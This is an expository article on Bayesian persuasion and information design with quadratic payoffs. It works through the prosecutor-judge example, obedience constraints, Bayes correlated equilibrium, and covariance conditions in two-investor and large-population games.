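# Bayesian persuasion when agents have quadratic payoffs

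## What the designer chooses and what the agents do

Bayesian persuasion is the part of game theory that studies how one party, the designer, can influence what other parties, the agents, do by controlling what they learn. The designer chooses what information will reach the agents, without paying or forcing them, and each agent then does whatever looks best given that information. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, compares this with two more familiar ways of changing behaviour, altering people's incentives and making an action easier to carry out. A school may place its students in better jobs by issuing only coarse grades, and a navigation service can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy reports about traffic. Persuasion works in both examples even though the agents know exactly how the information is produced and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule,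 the formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

In Bayesian persuasion, which most authors call information design when there are several agents, the designer chooses what each agent knows but not the game they play, unlike in the neighbouring field of mechanism design, where the designer chooses the game and takes the agents' information as given. Choosing what agents know is hard in general, because there are a vast number of ways to inform them. It becomes much easier when payoffs are quadratic, meaning that they involve actions and the uncertain fact only through squares, products and linear terms. Each agent's best action is then a linear function of what that agent expects, and the designer's problem reduces to choosing variances and covariances.

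### The order of events

The state, written ω, is the uncertain fact that affects payoffs, such as a defendant's guilt, the strength of demand for a product or the return on an investment. Everyone starts with the same probability distribution over the state, called the prior. The designer chooses a signal, which is a rule that fixes, for each possible state, the probabilities of the messages each agent will receive. Here, "signal" means the whole rule, not the message an agent receives. Authors also call the rule an information structure or an experiment.

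Events run in this order:

1. The designer chooses a signal and announces it to the agents.
2. Chance settles the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
3. Each agent receives the message that the rule produces for that state.
4. Each agent updates the prior to a posterior belief and chooses an action, and everyone collects a payoff.

Under the commitment assumption, the designer moves before the state is realized and cannot alter or hide a message afterwards. The designer needs a procedure whose results depend on the state, but does not need to learn the state. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose how accurate a diagnostic test to run.

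### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The designer is a prosecutor and the only agent is a judge. Both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. If she thinks them equally likely, she is indifferent, and the model assumes she does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and he must by law report the full outcome.

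With no investigation the judge acquits everybody, since 0.3 is below one half. An investigation that always uncovers the truth gets a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation does twice as well. It has two possible messages, g (for "guilty") and i (for "innocent"). A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. When the judge sees g, Bayes' rule gives her

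Pr(guilty | g) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and she convicts. When she sees i she is certain of innocence and acquits.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns g for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30. The judge convicts these 60, knowing that half of them are innocent, and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

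The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%. Each conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. If he obtains convictions with probability p, the defendant is both guilty and convicted with probability at least 0.5p, which cannot exceed 0.3.

### What commitment buys

If the prosecutor could rewrite the report, he would send g even when the investigation came back i. The judge would expect this, so g would carry no information and she would go back to acquitting everybody. Models of cheap talk, which go back to Crawford and Sobel in 1982, study senders in this weaker position, who can send any message whatever they know, with no direct effect on payoffs.

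Different constraints hold a designer to the announced rule in different settings. In the courtroom, the law is one of them. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. He will volunteer the unfavourable evidence anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point to clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol any patients, and to schools that commit to a grading policy.

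Kamenica adds an example that does not look like communication, the economist Edward Lazear's 2006 model of police patrols on a road. It has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem. Suppose the road is 100 miles long and there are 30 officers, each of whom can watch one mile. The fine is twice what speeding on a mile is worth to a driver, so drivers slow down wherever the chance of an officer is at least one half. If the police scatter at random over the whole road, the chance is 0.3 on every mile and everyone speeds. If they always sit on the same 30 miles, drivers obey on those 30. If they announce a 60-mile stretch and scatter at random within it, the chance there is one half and drivers obey on all 60. The signal is the predictability of the patrol, and the police keep their commitment by patrolling as they announced.

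Two assumptions of the model can be relaxed without changing its results. The prosecutor need not be able to uncover the whole truth, because the state can be redefined as the result of the most thorough investigation open to him. He also need not report everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes are the same if he sees the result privately and may withhold some or all of it, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he sends. Commitment is a strong assumption when the designer has no way to bind itself, but the model still gives an upper bound on the designer's payoff, since no other form of communication between the same two parties can give the designer more.

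### Beliefs must average to the prior

The judge's posterior is either 0 or 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average to her prior: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Every signal has this property because of the law of iterated expectations, by which your expectation now equals the average of the expectations you might hold after learning more. If the judge expected the evidence to raise her estimate of guilt on average, she should already have raised it.

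The same law holds for quantities as well as probabilities. Suppose the state is the return on a project, either 3 or 9 with equal probability, so the prior mean is 6. A signal sends the message "high" whenever the return is 9 and half of the time when it is 3; otherwise it sends "low". The message "high" then arrives with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. After "high", the return is 9 with probability 2/3, so the posterior mean, the expected value of the state after the message, is 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7. After "low", the return is certainly 3. The average posterior mean is 3/4 × 7 + 1/4 × 3 = 6, which equals the prior mean.

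Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging requirement, which they call Bayes plausibility, is the only limit on the beliefs a designer can bring about. Pick any list of posteriors, with probabilities that make them average to the prior, and some signal produces them. The recipe is short: in state ω, send the message meant to produce a given posterior with probability

(posterior probability of ω) × (probability of that posterior) / (prior probability of ω).

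The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 to occur with probability 0.6, so his investigation produces g with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty.

The variance of the posterior mean also cannot exceed the variance of the state. Suppose the state can be −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely. No signal can make the posterior mean −1 half the time and 1 the other half, even though these values have the required average of zero. A posterior mean of 1 requires certainty that the state is 1, and a posterior mean of −1 requires certainty that it is −1, so neither can occur when the state is 0. In the project example, the variance of the return is 9. Under no disclosure, the agent learns nothing, so the posterior mean is always 6 and its variance is 0. Under full disclosure, the agent learns the state, so the variance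 is 9. The signal with the messages "high" and "low" gives a variance of 3/4 × 1² + 1/4 × 3² = 3. The designer can set the variance of the posterior mean anywhere between 0 and 9, but cannot change its average.

### Why payoffs are quadratic

The judge's verdict jumps from acquittal to conviction at one half, and the prosecutor lives off that jump. Many decisions have no such threshold. A firm can produce slightly more or slightly less, and the usual model of an agent of this kind has the payoff −(a − ω)², where a is the action. The agent wants to match the state and loses the square of the miss. Write m for the agent's posterior mean. The expected payoff after a message is then

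−(a − m)² − (the variance of ω that remains after the message).

The second term does not depend on a, so the best action is a = m. The agent's choice therefore depends on the posterior only through m.

The agent's action equals the posterior mean, which averages to the prior mean under every signal by the law of iterated expectations. A designer who wants only to raise the average action therefore gains nothing from persuasion. If the designer cares about something other than the average action, whether disclosure helps depends on the curvature of the designer's payoff.

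When there are several agents, each one's payoff usually also depends on what the others do. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) study agents whose best action is a constant, plus one coefficient times the expected state, plus another coefficient times the expected average action. An agent who expects others to do more wants to do more if the last coefficient is positive (strategic complements) and less if it is negative (strategic substitutes).

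Many economic models have this form. In a market where price falls linearly with total output and each firm's cost is proportional to the square of its output, a firm that is unsure about demand chooses its output by such a rule. Output decisions are substitutes because a rival's extra production lowers the price for everyone. In the "beauty contest" that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published in 2002, each agent loses (1 − r)(a − ω)² for missing the state ω and r(a − ā)² for deviating from the average action ā. The weight r measures how much an agent cares about matching the others' actions, and the best action is (1 − r) times the expected state plus r times the expected average action.

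Network games fit too. There each agent responds to some of the others and not to the rest. Miyashita and Ui (2025), in *LQG Information Design*, use one about investment, and its smallest version has just two investors. Investor 1 chooses an amount a₁ at a cost of a₁²/2 and earns a return of ω + βa₂ on each unit, where β measures how the other's investment affects that return. The payoff is (ω + βa₂)a₁ − a₁²/2. Setting its expected slope to zero gives

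a₁ = E₁[ω] + βE₁[a₂],

where E₁ means "expected by investor 1, given the message received". Investor 2's rule is the same with the labels swapped. A positive β makes the investments complements and a negative β makes them substitutes.

### Where the model comes from

Research on quadratic payoffs is older than Bayesian persuasion. The economist Roy Radner published "Team Decision Problems" in 1962. Radner (2018) defines a team as a set of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. According to *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), Radner proved that in a broad class of team problems an optimal plan exists, and that it is the only plan no member could improve by changing their own part alone. One consequence is that when costs are quadratic and uncertainty is normally distributed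 (Gaussian), linear rules that no member could improve alone are best for the whole team. Economists later applied this linear-quadratic-Gaussian set-up to agents with conflicting interests, to study whether competing firms should share what they know about demand and whether public announcements do good.

Most of that work fixed the agents' information, or varied it within a narrow family. The idea of choosing freely among all signals came from other research. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used nearly the same mathematics to study repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not. In 2007, Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo studied a sender who controls a flow of public information about a two-valued state. Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, analysed a sender who shows a receiver a series of prospects that differ in their profit to the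 sender and their relevance to the receiver. The sender usually does best with partial disclosure, pooling profitable but less relevant prospects with less profitable but more relevant ones so that the receiver accepts both. Kamenica and Gentzkow then dropped the special assumptions and treated one receiver with general preferences.

In their 2013 paper, Bergemann and Morris joined the two lines of research by describing every outcome that could arise in a quadratic game with a very large number of agents, whatever information the agents had. Richard Clarke had shown in 1983 that firms facing uncertain demand would never find it optimal to share information. Bergemann and Morris overturned this conclusion by allowing richer signals, and found that the best arrangement for the firms may be neither silence nor full disclosure. Their results do not require an actual designer. In a later survey,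 they distinguish literal information design, in which a real designer has aims, from metaphorical information design, in which an analyst imagines a designer to find the limits of what could happen, such as the largest swings in output an economy could have under any pattern of information.

### Public and private signals

With more than one agent, the designer has to decide who sees each message. A public signal is one message that all agents see, while private signals are separate messages, each seen by only one agent. In Bergemann and Morris's Gaussian version, the public message is y = ω + ε, where the random error ε is the same for everyone, and agent i's private message is xᵢ = ω + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is specific to that agent.

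If a public message is the agents' only information, each agent knows what the others believe and, in equilibrium, can predict what they will do. An agent with a private message has to guess. Bergemann and Morris find that a more precise public signal strongly raises the correlation between agents' actions but only modestly raises the correlation between each action and the state. More precise private signals tie each action more closely to the state, but they make agents' actions less correlated with one another unless precision is already high.

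The two-investor example illustrates the effect. As before, let ω be 3 or 9 with equal probability. Let β = −1/2, so each unit one investor invests lowers the other's best investment by half a unit. The example compares no disclosure, full public disclosure, and private disclosure of the state to investor 1 alone. Each investor knows which arrangement is in force. Total investment is A = a₁ + a₂.

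| Signal | Investments (a₁, a₂) when ω = 3 | Investments (a₁, a₂) when ω = 9 | Variance of a₁ | Variance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure, public | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Full disclosure to investor 1 only | 1, 4 | 7, 4 | 9 | 9 |

Investor 1 reacts more to good news when investor 2 has not heard it. When both learn that the return is 9, each invests only 6 because it expects the other to invest heavily. When only investor 1 learns this, investor 2 still invests 4, so investor 1 invests 7. Total investment nevertheless rises less than under public disclosure, to 11 instead of 12, because only investor 1 responds to the news.

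Each investor puts in 4 on average in all three rows, and would do so under any other signal. Averaging both best-action rules over all messages and using the law of iterated expectations gives E[a₁] = 6 − E[a₂]/2 and E[a₂] = 6 − E[a₁]/2 whatever the signal, and the only solution is 4 for each. A designer who only wants more total investment therefore has no reason to prefer one row to another. A designer whose payoff is quadratic in the actions and the state may well prefer one, but only because of differences in the variances and covariances.

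## Write the agents' best responses as obedience constraints

Each agent does only what is best given the message, which limits the variances and covariances the designer can bring about. With quadratic payoffs, these must satisfy one linear equation per agent.

### The general quadratic payoff

Suppose there are n agents and the state has m components, ω₁ to ωₘ. Several components allow for agents who face different risks, such as farms with different rainfall. Miyashita and Ui write agent i's payoff as

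uᵢ = −(qᵢᵢ/2)aᵢ² + aᵢ(Σₖ rᵢₖωₖ − Σⱼ qᵢⱼaⱼ) + hᵢ,

where the sum over j leaves out agent i. The own-cost coefficient qᵢᵢ governs how quickly extra action becomes expensive. The interaction coefficient qᵢⱼ is the amount by which one more unit of agent j's action lowers agent i's return per unit, so a positive qᵢⱼ makes the actions substitutes and a negative one makes them complements. The state coefficient rᵢₖ is the effect of component k on the same return. The last term, hᵢ, can be any function of the state and the other agents' actions. It may matter a great deal to agent i's welfare, as a neighbour's pollution does, but agent i cannot affect it and so ignores it when choosing. The matrix Q collects the q's and the matrix R collects the r's.

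When qᵢᵢ is positive, agent i's expected payoff after any message is a downward-opening parabola in aᵢ, with its peak where the slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives

Σⱼ qᵢⱼEᵢ[aⱼ] = Σₖ rᵢₖEᵢ[ωₖ],

where Eᵢ again stands for agent i's expectation and the sum over j now includes agent i, whose own action is no mystery, so that Eᵢ[aᵢ] = aᵢ.

Now take two investors who put money into the same project. Each unit invested returns ω − a₁ − a₂, so the return falls as total investment A = a₁ + a₂ rises, and investor i's payoff is

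uᵢ = (ω − a₁ − a₂)aᵢ.

The state ω is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero stands for the usual level, and a negative investment means investing less than usual. Nothing is lost by this, because a different mean for ω would shift the average investments and leave the departures from them unchanged. Multiplying out the payoff gives −aᵢ² + aᵢ(ω − aⱼ), so the own-cost coefficient is 2 and the interaction and state coefficients are both 1:

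Q = [2 1; 1 2], R = [1; 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. The best response is aᵢ = (Eᵢ[ω] − Eᵢ[aⱼ])/2. Each extra unit from one investor lowers the other's best investment by half a unit, as in the earlier investment example with β = −1/2.

### One equilibrium for each signal

An equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent and message, that solves all the best-response equations at once. If a signal had several equilibria, the designer would not know which one to expect. Miyashita and Ui ensure that each signal has exactly one equilibrium by assuming that Q + Qᵀ is positive definite, which means that xᵀ(Q + Qᵀ)x > 0 for every nonzero vector x. Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped.

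There cannot be two different equilibria. Suppose there were, and let dᵢ be the difference between agent i's actions in the two after a given message. Subtracting one set of best-response equations from the other removes the state and leaves Σⱼ qᵢⱼEᵢ[dⱼ] = 0 for each agent. Agent i's message determines dᵢ, so multiplying agent i's equation by dᵢ, averaging over all messages and summing across agents gives E[d'Qd] = 0. But d'Qd is half of d'(Q + Qᵀ)d, which is positive unless every difference is zero, so the two equilibria must be the same.

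In the two-investor game, xᵀ(Q + Qᵀ)x = 4x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² + 2(x₁ + x₂)², which is positive for every nonzero x. The investment game of the previous section, where a₁ = E₁[ω] + βE₁[a₂], passes the test only when β is between −1 and 1.

A game that fails the test can have a single equilibrium when agents know the state and infinitely many under another signal. For example, let β = 2 in the earlier game. If both investors know ω, the only equilibrium is for each to invest −ω. Now suppose that ω has mean zero and that the investors learn nothing about it, but each sees a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The two numbers are jointly normal with correlation 1/2 and are unrelated to the project. An investor who sees t expects the other to have seen t/2. If the other invests c times the number seen, the best response is 2 × c × t/2 = ct, so every value of c gives an equilibrium.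 Investment depends on these irrelevant numbers in every such equilibrium except the one with c = 0.

### Recommended actions in place of messages

The designer only needs to send each agent a recommended action. This avoids a search over the space of all possible signals, which includes charts and forecasts and has no obvious structure.

To see why, take any signal and its equilibrium, and replace each message with the action the agent chooses after it. The agent may now know less, because several messages can lead to the same action. But that action was best after each of those messages, so it is still best for an agent who knows only that one of them arrived. With quadratic payoffs, the slope of the expected payoff at that action was zero after each message, and an average of zeros is zero. Every agent therefore acts as before. Economists call this the revelation principle. In the courtroom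 example, a more detailed investigation might have three findings that leave the judge 50%, 70% or 100% sure of guilt. She would convict after any of them, so she would also convict if she heard only "convict".

A rule for recommending actions is obedient if each agent, hearing only their own recommendation and expecting the others to follow theirs, wants to follow it. *Information Design in Smooth Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2025) states obedience for any game in which each agent's payoff is smooth and concave in their own action. For any set of recommendations that agent i might receive, agent i's marginal payoff must average zero over the occasions when the recommendation falls in that set. In the two-investor game, this marginal payoff is ω − 2aᵢ − aⱼ.

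Obedience is an equation here because actions can vary continuously, so an agent could gain from a small deviation unless the slope of its expected payoff were exactly zero. With only a few possible actions, obedience is an inequality. In an example from Bergemann and Morris's 2019 survey, a firm chooses whether to invest. Investing gains 0.55 in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. If the designer recommends investment with probability p_G in the good state and p_B in the bad one, the firm obeys whenever p_B ≤ 0.55p_G. The designer can therefore induce investment every time in the good state and up to 55% of the time in the bad one.

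A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of actions and state that satisfies obedience for every agent and in which the state follows the prior. When there is no uncertainty about the state, this is the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The central result, from *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016), is that the Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are exactly the outcomes that some signal can produce in equilibrium. Replacing messages with recommendations shows that every such outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Conversely, any Bayes correlated equilibrium can be produced by a signal that, in each state, draws a list of actions from the distribution conditional on that state and shows each agent only their own entry.

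The designer can therefore choose directly among outcomes and work out the signal afterwards. The set of outcomes to choose from depends on the agents' payoffs and the prior, but not on the designer's objective.

If the agents have their own information, each must find the recommendation best given that information too, so the set of attainable outcomes gets smaller. Suppose the firm in the survey's example has its own indicator of the state that is right 90% of the time. The firm then invests at least 72% of the time in the good state, whatever the designer does. Without the indicator, the designer could keep it from investing at all.

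### Two cautions about recommendations

The replacement argument shows that obedience is an equilibrium under the new signal, but there may be other equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, constructs an example with two agents, each of whom has a target action. A coin toss makes one of them the leader, who loses 1 by missing the target whatever the other does. The follower does best to hit if the leader hits and to miss if the leader misses. If the agents learn their targets and roles, the only equilibrium is for both to hit. If they learn only their targets, neither knows who is leading, and each does best on average to hit if the other hits and to miss if the other misses. Both hitting and both missing are then equilibria.

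Leaving out the roles thus hurts a designer who worries about the worse equilibrium. Whitmeyer proves that recommendations are enough in every finite game with an uncertain state only if the designer assumes that agents will play the best equilibrium. Quadratic games with Q + Qᵀ positive definite avoid this problem because every signal has just one equilibrium.

Another limitation is that recommendations in a Bayes correlated equilibrium may depend on facts that the designer would, in practice, have to learn from the agents, who may lie. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies a mediator who faces this problem in linear-quadratic games with strategic complements, where each player privately knows one relevant fact. In one application, firms compete on price and each privately knows its own cost. The mediator cannot improve on silence, whatever the distribution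 of costs, because the firms would not report honestly under any scheme that conveyed information. If the private facts concern demand instead, communication can work, but only when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Dai and Merotto use Bayes correlated equilibrium as a benchmark for what a mediator could achieve without having to get honest reports from the players.

### Two conditions on averages and covariances

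Obedience has to hold after every recommendation, and an agent may receive infinitely many. Two averages over all recommendations capture most of what matters.

First, average the best-response equation itself. By the law of iterated expectations,

Σⱼ qᵢⱼE[aⱼ] = Σₖ rᵢₖE[ωₖ] for each agent i.

These are n equations in n unknown averages. Q is invertible when Q + Qᵀ is positive definite, so the only solution is E[a] = Q⁻¹R E[ω]. Each agent's average action is therefore the same under every signal, as in the earlier investment example. In the two-investor game, the averages are zero.

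Next, multiply the best-response equation by aᵢ before averaging. Agent i's action depends only on agent i's message, so it can move inside the expectation. Subtracting the product of the averages leaves

Σⱼ qᵢⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = Σₖ rᵢₖCov(aᵢ, ωₖ) for each agent i.

In the two-investor game, this says

Cov(ω, aᵢ) = 2Var(aᵢ) + Cov(a₁, a₂).

The covariance condition ensures that investor i can't gain by reacting slightly more or less strongly to every recommendation. If the investor multiplies each recommendation by 1 + δ, where δ is small, the expected payoff changes by approximately δ[Cov(ω, aᵢ) − 2Var(aᵢ) − Cov(a₁, a₂)]. If the bracket were positive, the investor would gain by reacting more strongly, and if it were negative, by reacting less strongly, so it must be zero.

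An agent who already has some information must satisfy another equation of the same kind, with that information in place of aᵢ. If investor 1 has seen a number x₁, this equation is Cov(x₁, ω) = 2Cov(x₁, a₁) + Cov(x₁, a₂). It rules out recommendations that don't use what the investor knows.

The covariance matrix of the actions and the state must also be positive semidefinite, because otherwise no random variables could have those variances and covariances. Suppose the designer wants Cov(ω, aᵢ) = 1/2 and Var(aᵢ) = 1/4 for both investors, with no correlation between a₁ and a₂. The covariance condition holds, since 1/2 = 2 × 1/4 + 0. But then the correlation between each action and ω is exactly 1, so both investors must choose ω/2, and their actions cannot be uncorrelated.

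That game has five free numbers: the variances of the two actions, the covariance between them, and each action's covariance with the state. The covariance condition imposes two equations, which leaves three dimensions of choice, subject to the covariance matrix of the actions and the state being positive semidefinite.

### Why the conditions are enough when the state is normal

Both conditions hold under every signal and every distribution of the state with finite variances. Miyashita and Ui prove that the conditions are also sufficient when the state is normal. In that case, if a positive semidefinite covariance matrix satisfies the covariance condition and its state block equals the state's covariance matrix, some signal produces it.

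The proof builds the signal. Let t₁, …, tₙ be random numbers that are jointly normal with the state, have the desired covariances with it and with each other, and have the fixed average actions as their means. Agent i sees tᵢ as the recommended action. For jointly normal variables, conditional expectations are straight lines:

E[tⱼ | tᵢ] = E[tⱼ] + (Cov(tᵢ, tⱼ)/Var(tᵢ)) × (tᵢ − E[tᵢ]),

and the same formula holds with ωₖ in place of tⱼ. Now multiply the covariance condition by (tᵢ − E[tᵢ])/Var(tᵢ). Each covariance turns into the amount by which recommendation tᵢ moves agent i's expectation of another action or of the state. Adding the condition on averages gives

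Σⱼ qᵢⱼE[tⱼ | tᵢ] = Σₖ rᵢₖE[ωₖ | tᵢ],

which is agent i's best-response equation, and it holds for every recommendation. If tᵢ never varies, the condition on averages is the best-response equation. Following the recommendations is therefore an equilibrium, and because the game has only one, it is what the agents will do.

The proof uses normality twice. First, it makes conditional expectations linear, which reduces infinitely many obedience constraints to one, because the correct slope guarantees obedience at every recommendation. Second, the construction yields a normally distributed state, so it matches the prior only if the prior is normal.

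The designer can generate the recommendations by regression. If the state ω is one-dimensional with mean zero and variance 1, the designer sets tᵢ equal to its mean, plus Cov(tᵢ, ω) × ω, plus a normal error independent of ω. The errors for agents i and j must have covariance Cov(tᵢ, tⱼ) − Cov(tᵢ, ω) × Cov(tⱼ, ω). If no random errors can have these covariances, the joint covariance matrix of the recommendations and the state is not positive semidefinite.

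A recommendation rule can have the right covariances without being obedient. In the two-investor game, suppose the designer recommends ω³/15 to both investors. Since ω is normal with variance 1, the average of ω⁴ is 3 and the average of ω⁶ is 15. So Cov(ω, aᵢ) = 3/15 = 0.2, and Var(aᵢ) and Cov(a₁, a₂) both equal 15/225 = 1/15. The covariance condition holds, since 2/15 + 1/15 = 0.2. But each investor can work out ω from the recommendation. When ω = 1, the recommendation is 0.067, while the best response to an obedient partner is (1 − 0.067)/2 = 0.467.

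However, an obedient rule produces the same covariances. The designer recommends 0.2ω + η to both investors, where η is a shared normal error with variance 0.027. An investor who receives the recommendation x expects ω to be 3x and knows that the other investor will choose x, so the best response is (3x − x)/2 = x. Two rules with the same covariance matrix are worth the same to a designer with a quadratic payoff, so the designer can always use the normal one.

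If the state is not normal, the equations still hold, but Bergemann and Morris (2013) note that outcomes at the edge of the region the conditions allow may be unattainable.

### Checking some rules in the two-investor game

For each of four recommendation rules, the table compares the two sides of the covariance condition, Cov(ω, aᵢ) = 2Var(aᵢ) + Cov(a₁, a₂).

| Recommendation | Cov(ω, aᵢ) | Var(aᵢ) | Cov(a₁, a₂) | 2Var(aᵢ) + Cov(a₁, a₂) | Obedient? |
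|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (no disclosure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| ω/3 to both (full disclosure) | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 0.1ω + ε to investor 1, 0.1ω − ε to investor 2, with Var(ε) = 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.10 | Yes |
| ω/4 to both | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | No |

Under full disclosure both investors know ω, and the best-response equations reduce to aᵢ = (ω − aⱼ)/2, with the solution ω/3 for each.

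In the third rule, the normal error ε is independent of ω and enters the two recommendations with opposite signs. Suppose investor 1 is told to invest 0.4. The slope of ω on a₁ is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25 and the slope of a₂ on a₁ is −0.06/0.08 = −0.75, so investor 1 expects ω to be 0.5 and a₂ to be −0.3. The best response is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, which is the recommendation. A high recommendation is partly a sign of a better project and partly a sign that the other investor is investing less. Investor 1 cannot tell how much of the recommendation comes from each, but the recommended amount is the best response to the expected values of both.

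Recommending ω/4 to both investors would maximize their joint payoff A(ω − A), which is largest when total investment A is ω/2. But an investor who receives the recommendation x can infer that ω = 4x and that the other will invest x, so the best response is (4x − x)/2 = 1.5x rather than x. In the table, the left side of the condition (1/4) is larger than the right side (3/16), which means that each investor wants to react more strongly than the rule recommends.

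An obedient rule can treat the investors differently. If the designer tells investor 1 the state and investor 2 nothing, the actions are ω/2 and 0. Investor 1's obedience condition is then 1/2 = 2 × 1/4 + 0, and investor 2's is 0 = 0, so both hold.

For rules that do treat them alike, the conditions describe the whole set of possibilities. Let c stand for Cov(ω, aᵢ) and y for Cov(a₁, a₂). Obedience fixes the variance of each action at (c − y)/2. Positive semidefiniteness adds that the variance of a₁ − a₂ cannot be negative, and that the part of a₁ + a₂ that ω does not explain cannot have negative variance either. Together these give

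4c² − c ≤ y ≤ c/3.

For example, when c = 0.1, the covariance between the two investments can be anything from −0.06 to 0.033. At the top of the range, the investors always take the same action, as they do after a public signal. At the bottom, total investment is an exact multiple of ω because the errors in the two recommendations cancel out, as in the third rule in the table. Under no disclosure, c = 0 and the range is a single point. The range widens until c = 1/6, then narrows to a single point at c = 1/3, which is full disclosure. No symmetric rule makes both investors' actions covary more with the state than full disclosure does.

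### A very large population

Bergemann and Morris worked out the corresponding set in 2013 for a game with a continuum of agents, so many that no single one affects the average. All agents have the same best response,

a = rE[A] + sE[ω] + k,

where A now stands for the average action, not the total. The number r, which must be below 1, measures how much an agent wants to follow the average; s, which is not zero, measures how much the agent responds to the state; and k is a constant. Every agent's average action is (k + sE[ω])/(1 − r), whatever the signal.

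Let σₐ and σ_ω be the standard deviations of an individual action and of the state, ρₐₐ the correlation between two agents' actions, and ρ_aω the correlation between an agent's action and the state. When a recommendation rises by one unit, the best response to it must rise by one unit too. With normal variables this means

1 = s × (ρ_aω σ_ω/σₐ) + r × ρₐₐ,

because the first bracket is the slope of the agent's expectation of the state and ρₐₐ is the slope of the expectation of the average action. This is the covariance condition divided by the variance of the action. Solving for the standard deviation gives

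σₐ = s ρ_aω σ_ω / (1 − r ρₐₐ).

Since a standard deviation cannot be negative, ρ_aω must have the same sign as s. If actions are uncorrelated with the state, then σₐ = 0 and each agent always takes the same action, so random messages that carry no information about the state do not affect agents' actions.

The remaining restriction is the inequality

ρ_aω² ≤ ρₐₐ.

With very many agents, individual errors cancel out in the average action A, so the correlation between any two agents' actions comes entirely from variation in A. The variance of A is ρₐₐσₐ², and its covariance with the state ω is the same as an individual action's. Therefore ρ_aω² equals ρₐₐ if A is perfectly correlated with ω, and is smaller than ρₐₐ otherwise.

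In a unit square with ρₐₐ on the horizontal axis and ρ_aω² on the vertical axis, the feasible outcomes fill the triangle on and below the diagonal. Full disclosure is the top right corner, where both correlations are 1. On the diagonal, agents have only private messages with independent errors. On the right-hand edge, they all see one public message. Each point inside the triangle requires both kinds of message, and Bergemann and Morris show that only one combination of precisions (one divided by the variance of the error) produces it.

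If r = −1, s = 1, the state has variance 1, and the designer wants ρₐₐ = 1/2 and ρ_aω² = 1/4, the formula gives σₐ = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Their result gives a private message with error variance 8 and a public message with error variance 4. In equilibrium, each agent's action moves by 1/12 for every unit of either message. The variance of an action is (4 + 8 + 4)/144 = 1/9, with the terms coming from the state, the private error and the public error, in that order. All agents share the state and the public error, so the covariance between two agents' actions is (4 + 4)/144, half of the variance, as the designer wanted.

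The triangle is the same for every r, and s matters only through its sign. A researcher who observed only how closely people's actions track the state and one another could therefore not tell whether the actions were strategic complements or substitutes without knowing something about people's information. Bergemann and Morris show that any r below 1 can fit the data even if the researcher also observes the means and variances of the actions.

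How much actions vary depends on r. With complements, σₐ rises as agents' actions become more alike and is greatest under full disclosure. With substitutes, σₐ falls as actions become more alike, and when r is below −1, σₐ is largest partway along the diagonal.

Information that the agents already have removes parts of the triangle. For a given correlation between actions, a more precise initial private signal for each agent rules out outcomes in which actions are only weakly correlated with the state. An initial public signal rules out both very weak and very strong correlations with the state.

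When there are only a few agents, the formula for σₐ stays the same but the inequality becomes looser. With I agents it is

ρₐₐ − ρ_aω² ≥ −(1 − ρ_aω²)/(I − 1).

The right-hand side tends to zero as I grows, which restores the triangle. When I is finite, it also allows negative correlation between actions. This is impossible in a large population, because the variance of the total would be negative if every pair of actions were negatively correlated.

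The two-investor game has r = −1/2, s = 1/2 and I = 2, so the standard deviation of each action is ρ_aω/(2 + ρₐₐ) and the inequality becomes ρₐₐ ≥ 2ρ_aω² − 1. Under the rule with the opposite errors, ρ_aω is 0.354 and ρₐₐ is −0.75. The standard deviation is therefore 0.354/1.25 = 0.283, the square root of the variance of 0.08 in the table, and the inequality holds with equality. A correlation of −0.75 requires the errors in the two private messages to move in opposite directions, so no mixture of a public message and private messages with independent errors can produce it.

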